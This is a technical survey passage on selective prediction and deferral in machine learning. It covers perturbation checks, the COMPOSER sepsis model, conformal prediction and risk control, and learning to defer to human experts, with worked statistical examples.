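The top class probability still ranked errors fairly well under shift. For ViT-B/16, its AUROC averaged 0.854, compared with 0.878 on unchanged photographs. But even with a good ranking, selective risk can rise if errors become more common. Suppose 80% of right predictions and 20% of wrong ones score above a fixed threshold. Selective risk is 1.3% if the model errs on 5% of all cases, but 14% if it errs on 40% after conditions change, even though the score separates right from wrong predictions equally well in both cases.

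### Checking whether a prediction survives small changes

Another approach is to alter an image slightly, for example by rotating or blurring it, and check whether the prediction changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this with six small alterations. On unaltered test sets, the resulting score was worse at detecting errors than the top class probability for every type of network. For one group of networks its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

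Kalita and Singh prove that an alteration can change the prediction only if

gap between the two highest raw outputs ≤ √2 × size of the change in the raw outputs

The predictions that change therefore tend to be those with a small gap, and the class probability already gives these a low score. Maganti's more favourable results with flipped and rotated retinal images don't contradict this, because that study apparently didn't test the plain class probability.

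The alterations did help when the class probability was misleading. The score detected errors better than the gap did on some noisy images, but not under other kinds of shift. It also distinguished images that an attacker had altered to fool the network from ordinary images, with an AUROC of 0.83. The class probability had an AUROC of only 0.37 because it tended to be higher for the altered images. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, though fewer attacks then succeed.

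A model can also err when the proportion of each class changes. Suppose a pattern on a retinal scan is four times as common in healthy eyes as in diseased ones. If half of all eyes are healthy, an eye with this pattern has an 80% chance of being healthy. If only a fifth are healthy, the chance is 50%, but a model trained on data where half were healthy will still give 80%. Kalita and Singh found such a shift between the training and test data of a standard set of retinal scans, which partly explained why many wrong predictions persisted through all six alterations.

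Medical studies give further reason not to rely on one score everywhere. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues in which no score was best across medical images and shifts. *CURE-OOD* (2026) covers models that predict patients' survival from scans, under changes such as a different slice thickness. Several standard classifier scores did not reliably detect these changes, because a larger raw output from a survival model doesn't mean greater confidence.

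### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that declines on unfamiliar patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues developed COMPOSER, a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other records (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021). They trained it at one US hospital system and tested it there and at a second, using data on 515,720 patients in total.

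Before making a prediction, the system checks whether the patient resembles those in the training data. It condenses the patient's records into a short list of numbers and compares this list with two reference sets, one from hours with sepsis and one from hours without. For each set it calculates

p = reference cases at least as unusual as the patient / all cases in the reference set

where a case is unusual if it has little similarity to the rest of the set. If p is above 0.05 for either set, the model makes a prediction. Otherwise the system labels the hour "indeterminate". Suppose each set has 1,000 cases, and 20 of the septic cases and 30 of the others are at least as unusual as the patient. The two values of p are 0.02 and 0.03, so the system declines. If 80 of the septic cases were at least as unusual, p would be 0.08 and the model would make a prediction.

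Shashikumar and colleagues chose the reference cases according to how much data was missing and how far off the model's predictions were. The check therefore takes data quality and past errors into account as well as unfamiliarity.

In intensive care, COMPOSER declined to predict for 25–28% of hours without sepsis and 12–14% of hours with it. In emergency departments, the figures were 14–16% and 7–10%. It typically declined for every septic hour in only about 1% of septic patients.

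COMPOSER also raised far fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network. In intensive care at the second hospital system, it raised 0.043 per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for the network. In a 20-bed ward, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. In the emergency departments there, the rates were 0.038 for COMPOSER and 0.172 for the network.

Declining to predict is probably not the only reason COMPOSER had fewer false alarms than the ordinary network. The ordinary network also lacked COMPOSER's other features, such as a layer that gives less weight to old measurements. In intensive care, the difference was 0.253 false alarms per patient-hour, and COMPOSER declined on about a quarter of the hours without sepsis. Declining could explain the whole difference only if almost every one of those hours would otherwise have set off a false alarm.

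Such a large reduction is hard to reconcile with the share of alarms the paper reports as correct, which was almost the same for both models, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the network. Only about 3% of the hours were septic, so with 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour, at most about 9% of the network's alarms could have been correct. The two measures must therefore count alarms differently.

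Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low risk score. If staff treat both the same, declining to predict has the same effect as predicting that the patient won't develop sepsis. It prevents false alarms, but also any true alarm the model would have raised in that hour. Among other remedies, they suggest ordering more laboratory tests for some indeterminate patients.

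*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later system with a fallback for cases where COMPOSER does make a prediction but the risk score falls in an uncertain range. In those cases, a language model evaluates sepsis alongside other conditions that can resemble it.

### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

Two emergency departments in San Diego started using COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, in December 2022. The system alerted the nurse when a patient's risk was high. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the next five months with the previous two years. Of the 1,152 patients with sepsis in those five months, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model that accounted for earlier trends, the season and the patients' characteristics predicted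 that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference of 22 deaths.

This estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. The death rate before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so it actually fell by 0.8 percentage points. The other 1.1 points of the estimate come from the model's prediction that the rate would otherwise have risen. The reduction was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

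Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study can't show whether declining to predict contributed. The hospitals introduced the predictions, alerts, staff training and check for unfamiliar patients together, and no comparison group used the model without the check. Boussina and colleagues also didn't study the effects on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, although the check is mainly meant to spare them false alarms. To isolate the check's effect, a hospital could randomly assign patients to COMPOSER with or without it and compare false alarms, treatment delays and deaths.

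### Changing the deferral policy when uncertainty rises

A system can also respond to an unfamiliar case by changing how it decides who handles it. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for fraud detection. It builds on learning to defer, in which the system estimates how likely the model and each human expert are to decide correctly, then gives the case to whichever is most likely to be right. If it estimates 95% for the model and 90% for an analyst, the model decides. But if the payment is unlike any in the training data, the 95% may be far too high, and the estimate for the analyst may be wrong too.

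Pearson and colleagues therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty and use it to guide the choice of policy. One of the two methods in Pearson's thesis (2024), also called *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, checks how common similar payments were in the training data. Familiar payments are handled by learning to defer, while unfamiliar ones can go straight to a person, whatever the two estimates are.

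The other method still uses learning to defer but lowers the model's confidence on unfamiliar payments. One way is to multiply the model's raw outputs by a factor that shrinks towards zero as similar payments become rarer. With raw outputs of 3 for "genuine" and 0 for "fraud", the probability of "genuine" is 95%. With a factor of 0.1, it falls to 57%, which is below the analyst's 90%, so the payment goes to the analyst.

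Pearson and colleagues report that both methods outperformed the best existing methods in fraud detection and improved calibration. According to the thesis, the advantage was greatest under changing conditions. But the experts in the thesis were simulated, and the changed conditions came from noise added to the data, so the results don't show how well real analysts would handle a new kind of fraud.

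Both methods also work only if new frauds look different from past payments. Pearson notes that fraudsters adapt to detection. If they imitate genuine payments closely enough, the system will treat the frauds as familiar and leave its deferral policy unchanged.

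## Setting the threshold so that an error limit holds

Even when a score ranks errors well, an organisation must still choose a threshold. The third premise of the case for deferral is that this threshold keeps errors within the limit the organisation wants. Mathematics can help more with this premise than with the other five. A bank, for example, can use labelled tuning cases to set its threshold and prove an error limit for new cases. This works with any model and score, provided that the new cases come from the same source as the tuning cases.

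### How many tuning cases a 1% limit takes

Suppose a bank fixes its threshold in advance and then checks the model's decisions on tuning payments that score above it. If the true selective risk were 1%, each accepted payment would have a 99% chance of being right, and n of them would all be right with probability 0.99^n. This probability is at most 5% when

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

If the model makes no errors on 299 accepted payments, the bank can state with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 1%. The 95% refers to the draw of tuning cases. If the true risk were 1% or more, at most one in 20 such samples would be free of errors.

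A few errors make the same claim much more expensive. With k errors among n accepted cases, the upper limit b on selective risk solves

sum over j = 0 to k of (n choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = 0.05

| Errors | Accepted cases needed for "below 1%" | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |

If the bank stops at 299 cases, one error raises the upper limit to 1.6% and three raise it to 2.6%. The bank also can't respond to an error by labelling another 174 payments and testing again at the same 5%, because the second test raises the chance that a bad threshold passes.

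### Trying several thresholds

The same problem arises when the bank tries many thresholds on one set of tuning cases. Suppose it tries 20, all with a true risk just above 1%, and each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The thresholds share many of their cases, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

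*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The simplest correction for running several tests, Bonferroni, divides the 5% equally among the 20 thresholds. Each threshold then has to pass its test at the 0.25% level, which takes 597 accepted cases without an error instead of 299.

Fixed-sequence testing often gives up less statistical power. The bank starts with the strictest threshold and moves to looser ones, testing each at the full 5% and stopping at the first failure. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes by luck, which has at most a 5% chance. The bank has to choose the order before looking at the tuning data. The starting point also matters, because if the strictest threshold accepts only 200 tuning cases, it fails the test even if the model makes no errors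 on them, and the procedure ends. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points and split the 5% among them.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's search

Geifman and El-Yaniv find the threshold by binary search, which needs few tries. Let m be the number of tuning cases, δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and k the base-2 logarithm of m, rounded up.

1. Sort the tuning cases by score and put the threshold at the middle one.
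2. Count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and calculate the upper limit b with δ/k in place of 0.05.
3. If b is below the desired limit, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat until there have been k tries, halving the range each time.

With 5,000 tuning cases, the search tries k = 13 thresholds. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the tuning cases, the selective risk on new cases is no higher than the calculated limit. Dividing δ by 13 is enough if the true risk falls steadily as the threshold rises. Otherwise, the proof is incomplete, because the labels influence which 13 thresholds the search tries.

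The CIFAR-10 result in the first section, an error rate of 0.9% at 79% coverage, came from this search with a limit of 1% and δ = 0.001. The network had made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 accepted tuning photographs. Geifman and El-Yaniv report an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate, but their formula gives about 1.5% for these counts. The 1% limit held on the test photographs, but the tuning data didn't justify 99.9% confidence in it.

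### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a list of plausible labels instead of just one. The system can then make a prediction if the list has one label and decline if it has several. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the usual procedure. It works as follows for 99 tuning digits and a 90% target.

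1. For each tuning digit, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high value means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up if necessary.
3. For a new image, list every digit whose value is no higher than that.

If the 90th value is 0.7, the list contains every digit with a probability of at least 30%. The scrawl from the first section has 60% for "4" and 37% for "9", so its list contains both digits and the system declines to predict.

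The method works because the new digit's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it joins the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, even if the model is bad. The guarantee is that the list contains the true label with at least 90% probability, taken over the draw of both the tuning cases and the new case. (This literature calls that probability "coverage", which is a different quantity from the share of cases on which a model predicts.)

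A bank or hospital usually tunes a system once, and its tuning set may be unrepresentative by chance. Angelopoulos and Bates report that with 1,000 tuning cases and a 90% target, the rate achieved with a single tuning set is typically between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee also doesn't limit selective risk. Suppose 50 of 100 images get two labels, always including the true one, and the other 50 get one label, which is wrong for ten of them. Then 90% of the lists contain the true label, but the model errs on 20% of the 50 images for which it makes a prediction.

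### Conformal risk control

Some errors are matters of degree, such as the share of a tumor's pixels that a model misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to such losses. The engineer picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

(n × average loss on the tuning cases + largest possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

This is equivalent to assuming that the next case will have the largest possible loss. With 1,000 tuning cases, a largest possible loss of 1 and a limit of 10%, the average tuning loss must be at most 9.91%.

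The guarantee limits the expected loss, averaged over tuning sets and new cases. In a test on images of gut polyps, the limit on the share of pixels missed was 10%, and the average over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have gone over 10%. The guarantee allows this, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's allows at most a fraction δ of tuning sets to break the limit.

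The proof requires each case's loss to fall or stay the same as the setting becomes more cautious. Selective risk doesn't meet this requirement, because raising the threshold can increase it, as happened with the ten digits in the first section. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the requirement isn't met, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. An engineer can instead limit the share of all cases that the model accepts and gets wrong, because this share never rises as the threshold is raised. But if the share is 4% and the model predicts on half the cases, selective risk is 8%.

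Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a correction for selective risk itself. The method estimates how much the loss would change if the engineer left out one tuning case when choosing the threshold, and makes the limit stricter by that amount. On ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 tuning cases and a target of 90% accuracy, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy from just under 90% to slightly above. The Learn then Test procedure was much more cautious, as expected, because its guarantee has to hold for nine tuning sets in ten. Angelopoulos estimates the size of the correction by resampling the tuning data and has no proof that the estimate is accurate.

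### A robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it may pick the metal one. A language model proposes four possible actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select which options to keep. If one action is left, the robot carries it out, and if there are more, it asks the person to choose.

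The researchers sampled 400 scenarios for tuning and labelled the right action in each, which took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. They wanted 99% confidence that tuning on this particular set would meet the target. Their formula therefore requires tuning for about 89% to meet a target of 85%.

They tested the robot in an office kitchen with a target of 85% and compared it with two alternatives. One never asks for help. The other lists the most probable actions until their probabilities reach a total chosen to give the same rate of correct plans.

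| Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Adding up probabilities | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The robot met its target for plans but completed only 76% of tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures in carrying out a plan, such as dropping an object. It asked questions in 67% of scenarios, which raised the share of right plans by 25 points, so only a little over a third of the questions turned a wrong plan into a right one. When Ren and colleagues tried an older language model, GPT-3.5, without the physical robot, the share of right plans also reached 87%, but the model had to ask in 86% of scenarios.

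Tasks with several steps need a different calculation because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action. A sequence with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.4. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, the robot chose the right plan in 76% and completed the task in 74%. It asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials.

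The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. In the kitchen, a person who answered one question in ten wrongly could lower the share of correct plans by up to 7 percentage points, which would put it below the target.

### Individual patients and subgroups

A limit on average risk can hide large differences between cases. Suppose 5% of the patients a model accepts have an unusual anatomy, and the model errs on 20% of them and on nobody else. Its selective risk is 1%, but that figure is no use to a doctor treating one of these patients. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, in general, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual. One reason is that the tuning data may contain nobody with exactly the same measurements.

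A method can meet its overall target and still fail for an entire group. In Angelopoulos and Bates's example, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the lists always contain the true label for group A and never for group B, the method meets its 90% target.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, which requires enough tuning cases from each. To support a selective risk below 1% for group B, the organisation needs 299 accepted cases from that group with no errors among them. If the group makes up 10% of accepted cases, the organisation must collect about 3,000 accepted cases in total.

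Classes are harder to treat separately than groups because the true class is unknown when the system decides. Class-by-class conformal prediction avoids this problem by testing each possible label against the tuning cases of that class. For example, a bank might list "genuine" when its probability is at least 50% and "fraud" when its probability is at least 5%. A payment with a 2% chance of fraud then gets only the "genuine" label and goes through. A payment with a 20% chance gets both labels and goes to a reviewer. With a 90% target for each class, at most 10% of frauds go through automatically on average.

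The method breaks down when one class has very few tuning cases. With eight or fewer fraud cases and a 90% target, the position in step 2 is beyond the end of the sorted values. The method then has to put "fraud" on every list, so the bank can't approve any payment automatically.

### The 2026 benchmark with review costs

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) compared overall and class-by-class guarantees, with a target of 90%, on 15 data sets in which one of two classes was less common. The data covered loans, card fraud, disease and machine failures.

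| | One overall threshold | Class by class |
|---|---|---|
| Lists containing the true label, rare class | 30.5% | 92.2% |
| Cases deferred | 12.5% | 38.3% |

In a set of truck records, 1.7% of cases were failures of the air pressure system. The overall method listed the right label for under 1% of these failures, while the class-by-class method did so for 89.8%. The overall method could still meet its target, because missing every failure would lower its success rate across all cases by only 1.7 percentage points.

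Whether the extra deferrals are worthwhile depends on the cost of reviews. Singh and colleagues set the cost of a missed rare case at 10 and a false alarm at 1. They calculate the review cost at which deferring breaks even as

break-even cost = reduction in the cost of automatic errors per case / share of cases deferred

They report that when a review costs 0.5, a more cautious version of the class-by-class method costs an average of 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for a model that never defers and uses a threshold adjusted to the costs. They also report that deferring still saves money if reviewers err on fewer than 18% of cases.

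These savings are doubtful because the paper's figures conflict. Its summary table gives average costs of 0.021 for the cautious version and 0.340 for never deferring. The 0.021 apparently leaves out reviews, since the cautious version defers 72% of cases and reviewing them would alone cost 0.36. Adding the reviews brings its cost to 0.38, more than never deferring. Each review would have to cost less than about 0.44 for the cautious version to save money. The benchmark is good evidence that class-by-class guarantees protect rare cases, but weak evidence that they save money.

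### When new cases differ from the tuning cases

All these guarantees no longer hold when the cases in use differ from those used for tuning. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model for MRI scans that is tuned on equal numbers of infants and adults but used on a population with 5% infants. Suppose its lists of possible diagnoses include the right one for 98% of infants and 82% of adults. The average is then 90% on the tuning cases but about 83% in use.

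If the hospital knows the new mix, it can correct for it by weighting each infant in the tuning data by 0.1 and each adult by 1.9. This restores the guarantee if the link between scans and diagnoses stays the same. Reweighting wouldn't help the bank in the previous section, where a gang made payments that looked just like genuine ones.

For gradual changes, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest giving recent tuning cases more weight. This makes the threshold less stable, because older cases have little influence. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, even a very long record gives a threshold only about as stable as 200 equally weighted cases would. The error limit also holds only approximately, since nobody knows exactly how fast the cases are changing.

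### Meeting the limit by declining nearly everything

A guarantee still holds when the score is poor, but a poor score can make the system useless. With random scores, no threshold lowers the selective risk, so if a model errs on 10% of payments, a method that enforces a 1% limit has to decline to predict on all of them.

Even an informative score may leave little to automate when the task is hard and the error limit is strict. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's test on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the network classified only 21% of the photographs under a 2% limit and 60% under a 10% limit.

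In regression, the method gives a range instead of a list of labels, and the range may be too wide to use. A forecast that tomorrow's electricity demand will be between 500 and 1,500 megawatts could satisfy a 90% guarantee without helping anyone plan. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues that a system needs a reliable way to decline to predict when changed conditions widen its ranges this much.

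An organisation should therefore ask for the expected coverage along with the error limit. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes a single guarantee that covers the risk on accepted cases, the share of cases accepted, and the net benefit after the costs of deferral.

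## Deferring to an expert: who is likelier to be right on this case

The fourth premise of the case for deferral is that whoever receives the declined cases is more likely than the model to be right about them. A bank can keep errors among its automatic decisions below a strict limit and still do harm if the reviewer who gets the other payments is wrong about them more often than the model would have been. A confidence score concerns only the model's chance of being right, not the reviewer's.

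### The rule for a fallible expert

Let p be the model's chance of being right on a case and e the expert's chance. If an error costs L and asking the expert costs f, predicting costs (1 − p) × L on average and deferring costs f + (1 − e) × L. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

e − f/L > p

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that, with no penalty for deferring, the best possible system defers when the expert is more likely than the model to be right on that case. They note that a penalty is easy to add. In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) describe this rule as a generalisation of Chow's rule. A fixed penalty for declining has the same effect as an expert who is equally accurate on every case.

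A threshold based only on the model's confidence can make a system defer when it should predict, or predict when it should defer. Suppose a system defers whenever the model is less than 80% sure. On cases where the model has a 70% chance of being right and the expert 60%, the system defers and adds ten errors per 100 cases. On cases where the model has a 95% chance and the expert 99%, the system predicts, although the expert would avoid four of every five errors. Predicting in these cases is a mistake only if errors are expensive enough to justify the review fee. If a review costs $5 and an error $100, deferring costs $6 per case on average and predicting costs $5, so the system should predict. If an error costs $1,000, deferring costs $15 and predicting costs $50, so it should defer.

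Here are four invented, equally common groups of cases, with no fee for asking.

| Group | Model right | Expert right | Threshold of 80% | Comparing the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 99% | predict | defer |
| B | 90% | 85% | predict | predict |
| C | 70% | 60% | defer | predict |
| D | 60% | 90% | defer | defer |

Both systems send half the cases to the expert. The threshold gives an overall accuracy of 83.75%, barely more than the expert's 83.5% on all cases, and the comparison gives 87.25%. But a threshold of 65% would defer only group D and reach 86.25% with half as many reviews. Changing the threshold would therefore achieve 2.5 of the 3.5 percentage points that the comparison gains.

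The chance e is an average over everything the expert might know that isn't in the system's input. For example, a doctor can examine the patient, while the model has only the scan. This extra information matters more as models improve, because an expert with the same input as the model can't be right more often than the most probable label is. If a scrawl has a 60% chance of being a 4, a clerk who looks only at the scrawl is right at most 60% of the time. To do better, the clerk needs other information, such as the town name. Real models fall short of the best possible classifier, so experts can also outperform them by reading the same image better.

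### Training a model to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, which trains a model on an expert's past decisions as well as on the true answers. In their example, a model detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. A system that considers only the model's uncertainty would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should predict anyway.

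Their training objective adds up the loss of whoever decides:

total loss = sum over cases of (1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss

where s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it predicts. Replacing the expert's loss with a constant gives the older approach, in which declining has a fixed price. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, Madras and colleagues found that learning to defer could make the whole system both more accurate and less biased.

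The objective can fail in practice. When Mozannar and Sontag extended it to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the system learned never to defer. The network's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's loss did not change, so the model seemed the better choice for every image.

Counting the system's errors directly is also impractical. The count changes in jumps, which gives the training program no slope to follow, and finding the minimum is computationally hard even in simple settings. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute that treats "defer" as an extra class. A digit reader gets an eleventh output, and the softmax function divides 100% among all eleven. For one training example, the loss is

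loss = −log p(true label) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The second term is large when the network gives "defer" a low probability on an example that the expert got right, and it is zero when the expert was wrong. Because the probabilities add up to 100%, a higher probability for "defer" leaves less for the digits. After training, the system defers if "defer" has at least as high a probability as every digit.

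To see why this leads to the right decisions, consider many examples that look the same to the network. Their average loss gives each label a weight equal to its true probability and gives "defer" a weight equal to e. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are proportional to these weights, which means dividing each weight by 1 + e. For the two cases above, with only two plausible digits, the network should end up here:

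| True chances | p(likelier digit) | p(other digit) | p(defer) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 70%, expert 60% | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.375 | predict |
| Model 95%, expert 99% | 0.477 | 0.025 | 0.497 | defer |

Dividing by 1 + e doesn't change the order, so the largest output always corresponds to whichever of the model and the expert is more likely to be right. Researchers call such a loss consistent, meaning that if training finds the lowest expected loss among all possible functions, the decisions match the optimal rule.

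This version leaves out the fee for a review. Mozannar and Sontag's more general loss multiplies each option's log probability by how much cheaper that option is than the most expensive one. If an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.05, the true label gets a weight of 1, and "defer" gets a weight of 0.95 when the expert is right.

They also add an adjustable weight, α, to the first term on examples that the expert got right. An α below 1 shifts training toward the examples that the expert gets wrong. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the loss is then no longer consistent. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right and the expert 60%, and the expert errs equally often on both digits. With α at 0.5, the weight on the more likely digit falls from 0.7 to 0.49, below the 0.6 for "defer", so the system defers to the expert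 even though the model is more likely to be right.

### Estimates of expert accuracy above 100%

An organisation may want to know how accurate the expert is likely to be, for example to decide whether a review is worth its fee. In a perfectly trained network p(defer) equals e/(1 + e), so the estimate is

e = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer))

Even for an expert who is never wrong, p(defer) should be only 0.5. But the network can set p(defer) to 0.6, and the formula then gives an expert accuracy of 150%.

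Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert who was right on 75% of images in five CIFAR-10 classes and on 20% in the other five. The expert's estimated accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Capping the estimates at 100% left an expected calibration error of 7.6%, because the estimate was still 100% for many images on which the expert's true accuracy was 75%. Using p(defer) itself as the estimate was much worse, with a calibration error of 37% in a test where the expert was always right on seven of the ten classes.

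Their repair replaces the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no questions, an approach known as one-vs-all. The network estimates the probability that the digit is a 0, that it is a 1 and so on, and separately the probability that the expert will be right. Each estimate, q, is between 0 and 1, whatever the others are. With the logistic loss used in the experiments, the loss for one example is

loss = −log q(true label) − sum over other labels of log(1 − q(label)) − log r

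where r is q(expert right) if the expert was right and 1 − q(expert right) if not. The system still defers when the expert's estimate is at least as high as that of every label, and the loss is still consistent.

The calibration error in the CIFAR-10 test fell to 3.0%. Verma and Nalisnick also ran a test on images of skin lesions, using a second network as the expert. This network was 74% accurate and had patient details that the classifier lacked. The distance between the distributions of the expert's predicted and true error rates was 8.0 with the new loss and 26.7 with the softmax loss. A disadvantage of the new loss is that the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 100%. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

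Cao and colleagues later showed that the fault comes from the loss rather than the softmax function. The loss treats all eleven outputs as interchangeable, although they estimate different kinds of quantity. The ten digit probabilities must add up to 100%, while the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0% to 100% regardless of them. Cao and colleagues prove that any loss of this form built on a symmetric classification loss has the same fault, even without a softmax. The only available remedy is to overwrite the impossible values, as capping does, and that leaves the estimates too high. Their alternative uses a softmax for the labels alone and estimates the expert's accuracy separately, so the label probabilities still add up to 100%, which the one-vs-all version does not ensure.

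An invalid estimate can still lead to the right decision. If the model has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, a system that estimates the expert's chance at 150% will still defer. But the bank can't use that estimate to decide whether the review is worth $5 or which of two reviewers to pay.

### Joint training or a rule added afterwards

The methods above train the classifier and the deferral rule together. An engineer can instead add a deferral rule to a finished classifier without changing it, as in CoDoC, a medical screening system described in the next section. Madras and colleagues describe a simple version with two thresholds, like the bank's limits for approving and blocking payments. This version treats two skin lesions that both score 0.6 the same way, even if the doctor is 95% accurate on one kind and 55% on the other.

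A more flexible rule uses a second model to predict, from the case itself, the probability that the expert will be right. The system defers to the expert when this probability is higher than the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag list the trust score as one possible measure of that confidence, though an engineer would first have to convert it to a probability.

Joint training should help most when the classifier is too simple to fit all the cases. Mozannar and Sontag describe an example with two groups of cases, a classifier limited to a straight-line boundary, and an expert who is always right on the larger group. If the classifier is trained alone, its boundary is a compromise between the groups and may fit neither. Joint training allows the boundary to fit the smaller group, because the expert can handle the larger one.

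In their 200 trials on simulated data, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separately trained scores when α was 0, a setting where the classifier learns nothing from cases that the expert got right. It did no better when α was 0.5 or 1. Consistency is little help here because it assumes that the network can represent any function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of several early losses. With a restricted type of model, minimising these losses can fail to find an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule, even when one exists.

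The gains were smaller on real images and text. With simulated experts who knew some classes and guessed on the rest, joint training beat separate scores by an average of 1.0 point on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.6 points better when the expert knew between 30 and 90 of the 100 classes, and about equal otherwise. The next table gives the whole system's accuracy in three other tests.

| Test | Joint training | Separate scores |
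|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with 2,000 training images | 70.1% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with an average human labeller | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Tweets labelled as hateful, offensive or neither | 92.9% | 92.4% |

The large gain in the first row comes from a shortage of data. The separate method has to train two networks on the same 2,000 images, while joint training needs only one network.

The second row is closer to practice because the expert's answers came from the recorded choices of about 50 crowdworkers per image. Only 5,000 images had such answers, so Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on them to predict when the expert would err, then used its predictions to fill in the missing expert data for another 50,000 images. The missing data is easier to fill in because the loss depends only on whether the expert was right, not on which label the expert chose.

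The 1.2-point gain in that test required far more human work, because the jointly trained system deferred 48% of images and the separate scores deferred 21%. Each additional error avoided took about 23 additional reviews. If a review costs more than about 4% of what an error costs, the separate scores are cheaper. Using them was no more accurate than having the labeller work alone (95.2%), but the labeller reviewed only about a fifth of the images.

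The same figures show that an expert's average accuracy can be misleading, because images that were hard for the network were also harder for people. The jointly trained system's accuracy of 96.3% implies that the labeller was right on about 93% of the images that system deferred, compared with about 91% of those deferred using the separate scores.

None of these comparisons includes a threshold on the classifier's confidence alone, so they don't show how much an organisation would gain by replacing such a threshold. Verma and Nalisnick compared their one-vs-all method with several others, including confidence-based rules, at different limits on the share of cases that could be deferred. Their method was competitive on skin lesions and better on hate speech and galaxy images, but the experts in these tests were simulated too.

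A system can also become more accurate overall while treating one group worse. In one of the tweet tests, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often the system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The difference was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When separate scores decided who handled each tweet, the difference rose to 0.45. The combined system therefore needs its own fairness test, even when the classifier is good and the expert is fair.

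### Several experts and changes of staff

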